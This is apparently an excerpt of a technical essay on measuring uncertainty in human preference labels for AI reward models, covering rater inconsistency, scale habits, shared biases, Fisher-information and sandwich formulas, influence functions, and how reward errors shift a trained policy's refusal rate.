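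The filter may introduce a bias, because a rater can follow a clear rule and still vary within a theme. Suppose one rater scores every prompt about children at 90 and every prompt about finance at 20, while another scores mild prompts at 20 and severe ones at 90 on both themes. The first has no variance within a theme and passes as perfectly consistent. The second varies as much within a theme as between random prompts, and so fails.

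More consistent raters also tended to be stricter, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the mean harm rating. A developer who used this filter would mostly remove lenient raters, with no evidence that they made more mistakes, and the assistant might then refuse more often. In the budget, this would reduce a random error but could add a systematic one. Filtering on repeated identical items would be fairer, although it could still remove people who are torn. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so developers can't rely on those traits to screen recruits.

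### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang and colleagues studied contested pairs from both datasets and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories within four classes: vague prompts, style, refusals and errors in the answers. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to disagreement in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters also disagreed over formatting, technical level and literary taste. Vague prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases. For example, when asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one model introduced itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt. In MultiPref, 20% of contested pairs involved two refusals worded differently. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers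 concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater mistakes, though they agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa just under 0.6).

Some disagreement arises because raters are forced to choose one response. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the responses a rater finds reasonable from the one they pick when allowed only one. Two raters who find both answers acceptable may pick different ones and appear to disagree, but their ratings would match if they could mark every acceptable option.

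A reward model that had learned which pairs people disagree on would give the two answers in such a pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. One model, fitted to HelpSteer2's combined scores, separated the answers in sharply contested pairs almost as strongly as in pairs on which raters agreed. The average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points for agreed pairs, 1.22 for contested pairs and 1.34 for sharply contested ones.

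A small gap between a reward model's scores for two answers was no better than random guessing at identifying the pairs that raters sharply contested. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Bradley-Terry reward models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's gave 0.44 and 0.49. Reward models that predicted both a mean and a variance for each answer did better, with 0.62 and 0.58 and no loss of accuracy, but these scores are still weak. A developer who wants to know where people disagree will need several labels for at least some pairs.

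Later work on the same two datasets has mostly tried to find out which raters to trust, using a method that Dawid and Skene (1979) developed for errors in patient records. They assumed that each case has an unobserved true answer and that each observer has their own probability of reporting each possible answer, given the true one. The procedure guesses the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A and one who is right 60% of the time prefers answer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the ratings, the probability that A is better is now 0.9 × 0.4/(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 86%.

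*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this to MultiPref's 227 raters and estimated an average reliability of 0.65, where random choice among A, B and a tie would give 0.33. Some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%. When Huang and colleagues left out these ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed, a policy trained with DPO usually did somewhat better on standard benchmarks. One win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, but another fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

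Assuming one true answer is reasonable for a patient's record but doubtful for preferences. If 60% of raters like detailed answers and 40% like short ones, the procedure will tend to treat the majority's taste as the truth and the other raters as unreliable. This removes real disagreement from the labels, so the uncertainty budget will understate how much the result depends on which raters were asked.

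### Offsets and slopes

Even raters with the same preferences may use a scale differently. One may give a good answer 70 and another 95. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes these habits with two numbers for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward-model score + offset + error.

The offset is the rater's general level, and the slope is how strongly their scores respond to a difference in quality. Fitting a separate line to each person works poorly if they have given only a few scores, while fitting one line to everybody ignores their habits. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each person's estimate towards the average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

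ω = τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose offsets vary between people with a variance of 100, and one rater's offset appears to be 20 points above average. If V is also 100, ω is 0.5 and the method uses an offset of 10. With ten times as many scores from that rater, V would fall to 10 and the offset would be 18. The value of τ² comes from the data too, by taking the variance of all the raters' estimates and subtracting their average sampling variance.

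Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters. The typical error in predicting a held-out score was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a single line, which means scale habits account for roughly a sixth of the squared prediction error. The habits also seem fairly stable, because the reduction was still 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier scores and predicted later ones. However, predictions became worse for 28% of raters, and the method needed at least five scores from a person to beat the single line.

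The model still picked the preferred answer in exactly 68.3% of pairs, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. The offset is the same for both answers, so it cancels out when a rater compares them. Correcting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting slopes alone by only 0.74%. On MultiPref, where raters compare answers, the reduction was only 0.5%. Scale habits therefore add substantially to the uncertainty in scores but probably add little to the uncertainty in comparisons.

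Raj's method also failed with some base models, the language models on which the reward models were built. When Raj trained reward models on HelpSteer2's coherence scores, the correction raised the error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B, but lowered it by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B. A single run with Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so Raj grouped its scores by prompt instead of by person. These failures show that the correction depends heavily on the reward model, but they provide little evidence about how people use a scale.

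A rater's demographic group is a poor substitute for data about that rater. Of six characteristics in PRISM, only gender had a detectable relationship with offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained just 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, and 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed traits to interact. Most of the variance came from differences between prompts, which limited how much any trait could explain.

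### Errors that all raters share

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two common biases in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer wrong answers that are fluent. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals differ in how much they like length, but those differences need not average to zero. Suppose raters overvalue a long answer by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between raters. The mean of 25 raters then has a standard uncertainty of 0.1, and the mean of 2,500 has a standard uncertainty of 0.01, but both are centred on a value that is 0.3 points too high.

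Comparing raters with one another can't reveal an error they all share. To find it, a developer needs an outside standard, such as fact-checks or expert labels. A shared preference for longer answers is an error if the labels are meant to measure accuracy, but not if they are meant to measure which answers people will choose.

Labels from AI judges raise the same problem, since judges may share biases that people don't have. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, while each matched the human verdict only about 64% of the time. Most of their disagreements with people involved ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives clearer evidence of a shared bias. Its AI judge and ready-made reward models were much more likely than users to choose answers that used personal memories, and the judge predicted users' clear preferences only 60% of the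 time.

Judges can also be strict on one question and lenient on another, which a single offset for each judge would not correct. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that AI raters were consistently less severe than expected on the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech, compared with more specific questions about the comment.

AI judges do better on some tasks. For the second-language replies, the combined scores of three models correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and had almost the same mean. Their reliability was 0.93 when the three models were treated as a sample of all capable AI judges, and 0.98 when only these three were considered. An uncertainty budget should therefore have a row for the choice of judge, as it does for the choice of raters, unless the developer defines the measurand in terms of one particular judge.

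### What a dataset must record

Separating these sources of variation requires a dataset with an identifier for each rater, several raters for at least some items, and some items that the same person judges twice. Identifiers let researchers estimate each rater's offset, slope and lasting tastes. Items with several raters show how much people differ, and repeat judgments by the same person show how much of that difference is label noise. None of the datasets discussed here provides all three by design.

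| Dataset | Rater identifiers | Several raters per item | Same rater judges an item twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Yes | None reported |
| PRISM | Yes | Rarely | Some, by accident |
| PluriHarms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory-Aware Reward Modeling | Yes | No | 75 comparisons |

Suppose raters agree with themselves 80% of the time when they judge the same item twice, and with one another 65% of the time. If errors are independent, each rater's error rate is 11%. Two raters who share a preference would then agree 80% of the time, and two with opposite preferences 20% of the time. Agreement of 65% therefore means that three-quarters of rater pairs share a preference and one-quarter have opposite preferences. Without the repeated items, a developer could explain the same 65% by an error rate of 23% and no difference in preferences.

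It also helps to record the order in which the answers appeared and, because raters' standards drift, the time of each label. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats would still leave one person's self-agreement uncertain by about 9 percentage points, which is too much to decide whom to dismiss. The average over 50 such raters would be uncertain by only 1 or 2 points, which is enough to fill in the uncertainty budget's row for inconsistency.

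## Can formulas carry the uncertainty from labels to reward?

For one simple kind of reward model, a short calculation turns the randomness of the labels into an uncertainty for the reward. In this kind of model, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, which are numbers that describe an answer:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + ….

The features φ usually come from a language model with its final layer removed, and training only has to find the weights θ. Features are necessary because an answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, but all the comparisons together can determine a set of shared weights. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked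 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model taking part in over 26,000.

### From curvature to uncertainty

For comparison i, let zᵢ be the features of answer A minus those of answer B, and let yᵢ be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A the probability pᵢ = σ(θ · zᵢ), so fitting the reward model is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The slope of the loss for one comparison is (pᵢ − yᵢ)zᵢ. Differentiating once more and adding up all the comparisons gives the curvature of the loss, which statisticians call the Fisher information:

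H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The outer product zᵢzᵢᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of entries in zᵢ. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the label yᵢ does not appear in the second derivative. H therefore depends on the pairs and the weights, but not on which answers won.

The fitted weights are those at which all the slopes add up to zero. At the true weights, the slopes add up to some random vector g instead, because raters' choices are partly random. Each label has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so g has covariance H. To bring the sum back to zero, the fit moves the weights by about −H⁻¹g, and the covariance of this shift is H⁻¹HH⁻¹, which is H⁻¹. For two answers with feature difference d, the uncertainty of the gap between their scores follows:

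cov(θ) ≈ H⁻¹ and u(gap)² ≈ dᵀH⁻¹d.

This works for any two answers with known features, including pairs that no rater has compared. With 2,048 features, H has about 4 million entries, and a computer can easily invert a matrix of that size.

For example, an assistant might either decline to answer a certain kind of medical question (reply A) or answer it in full (reply B). Raters compare the two replies 400 times and choose A in 52% of cases. The reward model needs only one feature, 1 for declining and 0 for answering, so every z is 1 and θ is the reward gap between A and B. The estimated gap is log(0.52/0.48), or 0.080. The curvature is 400 × 0.52 × 0.48, or 99.8, which gives a standard uncertainty of 1/√99.8, or 0.100. Since the uncertainty is larger than the gap, these labels don't show which reply people prefer.

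The law of propagation from the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* gives the same result when the 400 labels are the inputs. Changing one label from B to A raises the gap by the sensitivity coefficient, 1/99.8, or 0.010. A single label has a standard uncertainty of √(0.52 × 0.48), or 0.50, so it contributes 0.005 to the gap's uncertainty. Together, the 400 labels contribute √400 × 0.005, or 0.100.

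The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) shows which comparisons provide the most information. It is 0.25 when raters are evenly split and 0.01 when 99% of them agree. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. They selected the pairs for labelling that most increased the determinant of H, a measure of the total information. With the same number of labels, reward models trained on these pairs generally ranked new answers better than models trained on pairs chosen by the other methods they tried. The labels came from existing reward models rather than people. The experiment supports using H to compare possible labels, but it doesn't test whether the uncertainties are the right size.

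The Laplace approximation is the same calculation with a prior, an assumption about the weights made before any labels are collected. If each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance s², the covariance becomes (H + I/s²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With s = 1, the example hardly changes. With s = 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.040 and its uncertainty to 0.071, because the prior now counts as much as the 400 labels. The prior also keeps the uncertainty finite for features that never differ between the answers in a training pair, but that uncertainty equals s, which the developer chose.

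### Labels from the same rater

The calculation so far assumes 400 independent labels. If 20 people gave 20 labels each, the labels from one person would share that person's tastes. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this as the correlation between two labels from the same rater. A value of 0.1 sounds small, but here it means that raters' individual rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With m labels per rater, the variance grows by the design effect:

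1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

The uncertainty of the gap is therefore 0.100 × √2.9 = 0.170, and the 400 labels provide only as much information as 138 independent ones. The table shows the effect of collecting the labels in other ways.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Design effect | Uncertainty of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 1.9 | 0.138 |
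| 20 | 20 | 400 | 2.9 | 0.170 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 20.9 | 0.145 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 20 people reduces the uncertainty less than spreading the original 400 labels over 40 people. Even with unlimited labels from those 20 people, an uncertainty of 0.14 would remain.

For a reward model with many features, the sandwich formula makes this adjustment without a separate estimate of ρ. It adds up the slopes of each rater's labels, g_r = Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)zᵢ, and uses the variation between raters in place of the middle H in H⁻¹HH⁻¹:

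cov(θ) ≈ H⁻¹ (Σ g_r g_rᵀ) H⁻¹, summing over raters.

The name comes from the two outer copies of H⁻¹. If labels are independent, the middle term is close to H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹. In the example, the middle term is about 2.9 times H, so the uncertainty is again 0.170.

The sandwich formula needs many raters, even if each rater gives many labels. With 20 raters, the estimate of 0.170 is itself uncertain by roughly 16%. With 40 raters and 2,048 features, the middle term can contain variation in at most 40 independent directions, so the formula would assign zero uncertainty to the remaining 2,008. The formula also requires a rater identifier for every label.

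### Errors that more labels do not remove

Both formulas describe how much the fitted reward varies from one set of labels to another. They leave out any error that shifts every set of labels in the same way. Even purely random mistakes can cause such a shift. If raters click the wrong answer at a rate e, regardless of what the answers contain, a true preference p appears in the labels as

q = e + (1 − 2e)p.

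If 80% of people really prefer A and 20% of clicks are wrong, A wins only 68% of comparisons. The estimated reward gap, measured in log-odds, shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, and more labels only make the estimate more precise around 0.75. At this error rate, no estimated gap can exceed 1.39, because even an answer that everyone prefers wins only 80% of the time. Large gaps therefore shrink more than small ones, although their order stays the same.

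A developer who knows e can reverse the calculation with p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e), but this magnifies the random error. With 400 independent labels, the corrected gap of 1.39 has an uncertainty of 0.24, compared with 0.125 if nobody had made mistakes. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.125 would take almost four times as many labels.

The correction also depends heavily on the value assumed for the error rate e. If the true rate is 20%, the corrected gap is 1.14 when the developer assumes 15% and 1.82 when the developer assumes 25%. Small repeat tests leave e very uncertain. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, give or take 11 percentage points, corresponds to an error rate between 12% and 31%, and to a corrected gap between 1.0 and almost 4.

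Another approach is to estimate which labels are unreliable and give them less weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this after flipping 10% to 30% of about 20,000 labels at random. Judged by a reward model, policies trained with the weights had win rates of 53% to 55% against policies trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The method didn't use any record of which labels were flipped, but the flips were unrelated to the answers' content, which makes them easier to find than mistakes that follow a pattern.

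Mistakes with a pattern can do more damage. Suppose a judge, human or AI, chooses A with probability qᵢ when the target population would choose it with probability pᵢ. Repeating the earlier derivation, with this difference in place of chance variation, gives an approximate shift in the weights:

shift in θ ≈ H⁻¹ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ.

The sum depends on whether the judge's errors correlate with a feature. If a judge favours the longer answer, then (qᵢ − pᵢ) has the same sign as the difference in length on every pair, and the errors accumulate in the weight on length. Errors unrelated to any feature tend to cancel. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point for linear rewards. It also warns that a judge's errors may cancel over ordinary comparisons but not over pairs selected to be informative, so a selection method that reduces the variance can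 increase the bias.

The shift formula is a straight-line approximation. For the example with 20% wrong clicks, it predicts that the gap changes by −0.75, while the actual change is −0.63.

### Raters who differ in reliability

Error rates also differ between people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, include this in the reward model by giving each rater a factor c, which they call rationality:

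P(A preferred to B) = σ(c · [r(A) − r(B)]).

For a gap of 2, a rater with c = 1 chooses A 88% of the time and one with c = 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time. A rater with c = 0 guesses, and one with a negative c tends to pick the worse answer. The factor c is a weighted sum of the rater's characteristics, such as age, education and experience with language models. Fitting the model means estimating these weights, γ, along with the reward weights, θ.

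Fitting both at once is harder than logistic regression, because the loss no longer has a simple bowl shape. It does have one in θ when γ is fixed, and in γ when θ is fixed, so Liu and colleagues alternate between small steps in each. They prove that the estimates approach the true weights and that their errors become normally distributed, as in the simpler case. The proof makes several assumptions:

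- The reward is linear in known, bounded features.
- Rationality is linear in known characteristics, with one part fixed in advance. Otherwise, doubling c and halving r would give the same probabilities.
- The features and characteristics vary enough in the data to determine every weight.
- The two sets of weights interact only weakly, and the search starts close to the true values.
- The comparisons are independent.

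Under these conditions, with n comparisons, the variance of an answer's score is approximately

u(r)² ≈ φᵀJ⁻¹φ/n, where J = I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ.

I_θθ is the average curvature per comparison with respect to the reward weights, I_γγ is the same for the rationality weights, and I_θγ and I_γθ describe how the two sets of weights interact. The subtraction reduces the information about the reward because some of the data is needed to estimate the raters' rationality.

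In simulations with three reward weights and two rationality weights, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true weights about 95% of the time. The intervals for the reward of particular answers contained the true reward 92% to 94% of the time with 200 or 400 comparisons, and 95% of the time with 600. The researchers generated the data from the same model they fitted, so these simulations show that the formula is correct when its assumptions hold.

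For real data, they used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with 2,048 features from a small language model, OPT-1.3B. Estimated rationality was 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group (95% interval 0.277 to 0.289). Fluent English had a much smaller effect of 0.009 (interval 0.004 to 0.014).

The PRISM intervals are probably too narrow, because the comparisons came from 1,500 people, about 28 each, and the recorded characteristics of each person are the same for all of their comparisons. If the intraclass correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 3.7, the intervals would be almost twice as wide, and the effect of fluent English would be indistinguishable from zero. The name "rationality" can also mislead, because people with minority tastes will appear less rational, much as they appear less reliable in Dawid and Skene's method.

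Liu and colleagues also tested whether one answer's reward was significantly higher than another's. They compared a reply from each of two language models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Dolly-v2-7B, to 805 prompts and counted a tie whenever the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, so its wins outnumbered its losses by only six. (The researchers intended this as a demonstration of the method rather than a verdict on the two models.)

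For these intervals, they added the variances of the two scores, reasoning that the answers came from different models. But both scores use the same estimated weights θ, so their errors are correlated even if the answers are unrelated. The correct variance is dᵀJ⁻¹d/n, where d is the difference between the answers' features. Any error that affects both scores equally then cancels. The two intervals reported in full, for a film review and a cocktail recipe, have almost the same half-width, 1.16, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is common to all answers. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.9, the half-width would fall to 0.37, and many ties might become wins or losses. *RewardUQ* sets similarly cautious bounds by subtracting the lower limit for one answer from the upper limit for the other.

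### Choosing answers by their lower bounds

Confidence intervals can also change which answer a system returns. Liu and colleagues propose a pessimistic version of best-of-n that returns the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest score. For a 95% interval, this bound is r − 1.96u, where r is the score and u is its uncertainty. If one answer scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.8 and another scores 1.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2, their lower bounds are about 0.4 and 1.3, so the system returns the second. The researchers prove that the expected loss compared with always choosing the best answer shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training comparisons. This loss depends on how well the training data cover good answers, and poor coverage of bad ones matters less.

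They tried this on 805 prompts, with up to 128 answers to each, and used a stronger reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, to judge the chosen answers.

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary best-of-n | Pessimistic best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic version scored 1% to 2% higher each time. When three other variants of best-of-n are included, it did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, though the researchers don't report how much these results would vary with other prompts or labels. Scores fell under both methods when the number of answers rose from 40 to 128, so the lower bounds didn't stop the system from choosing answers that the original reward model overrated. One likely reason is that uncertainty common to all the answers lowers every bound by the same amount, which doesn't change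 how the answers rank.

### One label at a time

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example had been missing. For the linear reward, removing label i changes the gap by about

dᵀH⁻¹(pᵢ − yᵢ)zᵢ.

A rater's influence is the sum of the influences of all their labels. Suppose one of the 20 raters in the medical example chose A in 16 of 20 cases. The formula predicts that removing this rater would lower the gap by 0.056. Refitting without them lowers it by 0.059. The sum of the raters' squared influences is exactly the variance in the sandwich formula, so tests of influence functions also test that formula indirectly.

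The small shortfall in the rater example arises because removing labels also reduces the curvature, which the formula holds fixed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that this effect can be large. They fitted logistic regressions, which are mathematically the same kind of model as the linear reward, to fixed features of images, sounds and emails, then removed up to 5% of the examples and refitted. Influence functions typically underestimated the change, but became accurate when examples far outnumbered features.

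They correct the underestimate by dividing each example's influence by 1 − hᵢ. Here hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢᵀH⁻¹zᵢ is the example's leverage, which measures how much the example determines its own prediction. This correction brought the predictions close to the refitted results in nearly every case. Without a prior, the leverages add up to the number of features, so their average is the number of features divided by the number of comparisons. With 2,048 features, the average is 0.06 for 34,000 comparisons and 0.41 for 5,000. In the smaller dataset, the uncorrected formula would understate a typical label's effect by a factor of about 1.7.

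Influence functions are less accurate for neural networks whose features also change during training. The usual test retrains a network on many random halves of its data and correlates the results with the influence functions' predictions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.464 for GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Retraining with another seed also changes the results, which lowers the measured correlation. Vary and colleagues estimate that the correlation would be only about 0.48 without this noise, so most of the error comes from the predictions themselves.

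Seeds mattered much more in an image classifier that Vary and colleagues trained from scratch, where the variance between seeds was 3.4 times the variance caused by changing the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found almost no correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a single example in individual training runs, but the correlation approached 90% after averaging over hundreds of seeds. Influence functions can therefore predict the average effect of a label reasonably well in some networks, but they don't predict the variation between seeds, which needs a separate row in the budget.

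Researchers have mainly used influence functions on preference data to find bad labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped 6.6% of 15,000 labels so that they favoured longer answers. They then looked for labels that made a reward model based on Llama-3-8B worse at recognising good, concise answers. Influence functions scored 0.80 at detecting the flips, compared with about 0.6 for other statistical methods and 0.5 for random guessing. In Anthropic's original labels, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

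These results show that influence can rank labels usefully, but an uncertainty budget requires the size of each effect. Min and colleagues couldn't compare their influence values with exact ones because exact calculation is infeasible for a model of that size. The ranking also depended on the examples used to define good answers. When those examples came from a different dataset, the detection score dropped to 0.62.

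Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, retrained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B after removing labels. Removing the 10% of labels that influence functions ranked most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Removing the 30% ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to about 56%. A simpler method that leaves out the curvature H was better at finding helpful labels, since removing the ones it ranked highest reduced accuracy to chance. The experiment was small and used only very short summaries without the original posts, but it gives little reason to trust the curvature estimates for a trained network.

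### Where the formulas fail

Most reward models adjust their features during training, whereas the formulas treat them as exact. A common workaround is to apply the Laplace approximation only to part of the network. *RewardUQ* lists examples that use either the final layer or a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added for fine-tuning. The result leaves out uncertainty in all the other weights. (How it compares in practice with the spread of an ensemble is a separate question.)

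Developers also tend to stop training before the slopes add up to zero, to avoid overfitting. In the medical example, a fit that starts from zero and stops halfway would give a gap of 0.040 instead of 0.080. Across repeated sets of independent labels, the gap's standard deviation would be about 0.050, while the formula would still give 0.100. The formula would overstate the variation and leave out the bias towards zero.

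The loss of a neural network can have many minima, and H describes the loss only near one of them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the curvature is often zero or negative in some directions, so H⁻¹ may not exist or may imply negative variances. Adding a constant to H avoids these problems but changes what the formula estimates. Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for neural reward models, but it applies only to models that come close enough to the lowest possible loss, and they call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches that minimum. Their bound also shrinks very slowly when there are many features. With 2,048 features and a fairly smooth reward function, a thousand times as many labels would barely change it.

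*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) observes that developers often can't verify whether the Bradley-Terry formula fits a given dataset. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward gives all three answers the same score, although every pair has a clear favourite. With enough labels, the uncertainty of each gap between scores becomes tiny. The sandwich formula correctly estimates how much the fitted scores vary from sample to sample, even when the preference model is wrong, but it can't measure how far those scores are from people's actual preferences.

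Finally, the formulas can understate uncertainty for answers unlike those in the training data. The term dᵀH⁻¹d is correctly large when a new answer has unusual feature values, but it can be small when the answer differs in a way the features don't capture. For example, if every source cited in the training answers was real, the features may capture only whether an answer cites a source. An answer with an invented source would then get the same score and the same small uncertainty as one with a real source. Such answers may be rare at first, but policy training makes them more common if their scores are high.

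## What happens to an error in the reward when a policy is trained on it?

An error in a reward model's scores affects a policy only if it changes the relative probabilities of answers. The ideal policy weights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the KL coefficient. A score that is too high by d therefore multiplies the answer's weight by exp(d/β), before the weights are rescaled into probabilities.

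### The policy's sensitivity coefficient

Let g(x, y) describe the behaviour of interest, for example 1 if answer y is a refusal and 0 if it is not. The average of g over the policy's answers is then the refusal rate, G. When d is small compared with β, exp(d/β) is roughly 1 + d/β, and after rescaling the probability of each answer changes by

change in π(y | x) ≈ π(y | x) · [d(x, y) − average d]/β.

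An answer gains probability if the reward model overrates it by more than it overrates the policy's answers on average. Multiplying each change by g and adding them up gives

change in G ≈ Cov(g, d)/β,

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's own answers to the prompt. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusing, it equals G(1 − G) times the average error on refusals minus the average error on other answers.

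An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has zero covariance with any behaviour, so it does no harm. Errors unrelated to whether an answer is a refusal mostly cancel in their effect on the refusal rate. Suppose 10% of answers are refusals, β is 0.2, and the policy spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 answers. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically move the refusal rate by 0.15 percentage points. If the reward model instead overrated every refusal by 0.1, the rate would rise by about 5 points.

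An error in the reward can be correlated with refusals even if nobody misjudged a refusal. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers by 0.3, and 80% of full answers are long but only 20% of refusals are. The average error is then 0.24 on full answers and 0.06 on refusals. With β at 1, the formula predicts that the refusal rate falls from 10% to 8.4%, and the exact figure is 8.5%.

Two papers prove a version that holds for errors of any size. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give it for any behaviour, and Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give it for any second reward that serves as a yardstick:

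G(trained) − G(starting) = Cov₀(g, w), where w = exp(r/β)/(average of exp(r/β)).

Here Cov₀ and the average are over the starting policy's answers. Replacing the starting policy with the trained one, and r with d, gives the exact effect of an error. Replacing the exponential with its linear approximation then gives the simple formula.

### One formula from labels to behaviour

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ, an error in the weights θ produces an error in every score. The sensitivity of G to each weight is the covariance between the behaviour and that feature, divided by β. Writing a for the list of these covariances, averaged over the test prompts, and combining it with the covariance of the weights gives

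u(G)² ≈ aᵀ cov(θ) a / β².

The matrix cov(θ) is H⁻¹ if the labels are independent, and the sandwich formula gives it if each rater gave several labels. The covariance that Liu and colleagues derived for raters of differing reliability can also be used as cov(θ). Changing label i from B to A moves G by about aᵀH⁻¹zᵢ/β, so the formula can also estimate how much a single label changes behaviour.

Calculating a requires only a sample of the policy's answers and their features, not retraining. Testing on more prompts makes the estimate of G more precise but doesn't reduce u(G), because the same weights apply to every prompt. Errors in the weights cancel across prompts only if a feature is associated with refusing on some prompts and answering on others.

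In the medical example, 400 independent labels gave a gap of 0.080 in favour of declining (reply A) over answering in full (reply B), with a standard uncertainty of 0.100. Suppose the starting policy gives each reply half the time. With β at 0.2, the trained policy chooses A with probability σ(0.080/0.2), or 60%. The covariance between declining and the single feature is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24, so the standard uncertainty of that probability is 0.24 × 0.100/0.2, or 12 percentage points. Changing one of the 400 labels moves the probability by 1.2 points. If 20 raters had given 20 labels each, with the intraclass correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, the standard uncertainty would be 0.170 for the gap and about 20 points for the probability.

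The table compares the straight-line formula with an exact conversion of the gap's 95% range.

| Raters choosing A | β | Policy chooses A | Standard uncertainty by the formula | 95% range, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1 | 52% | 2.5 points | 47% to 57% |
| 52% | 0.2 | 60% | 12 points | 36% to 80% |
| 52% | 0.05 | 83% | 28 points | 9% to 99.6% |
| 52% | 0.01 | 99.97% | 0.3 points | 0% to 100% |
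| 70% | 0.2 | 98.6% | 0.8 points | 96% to 99.5% |

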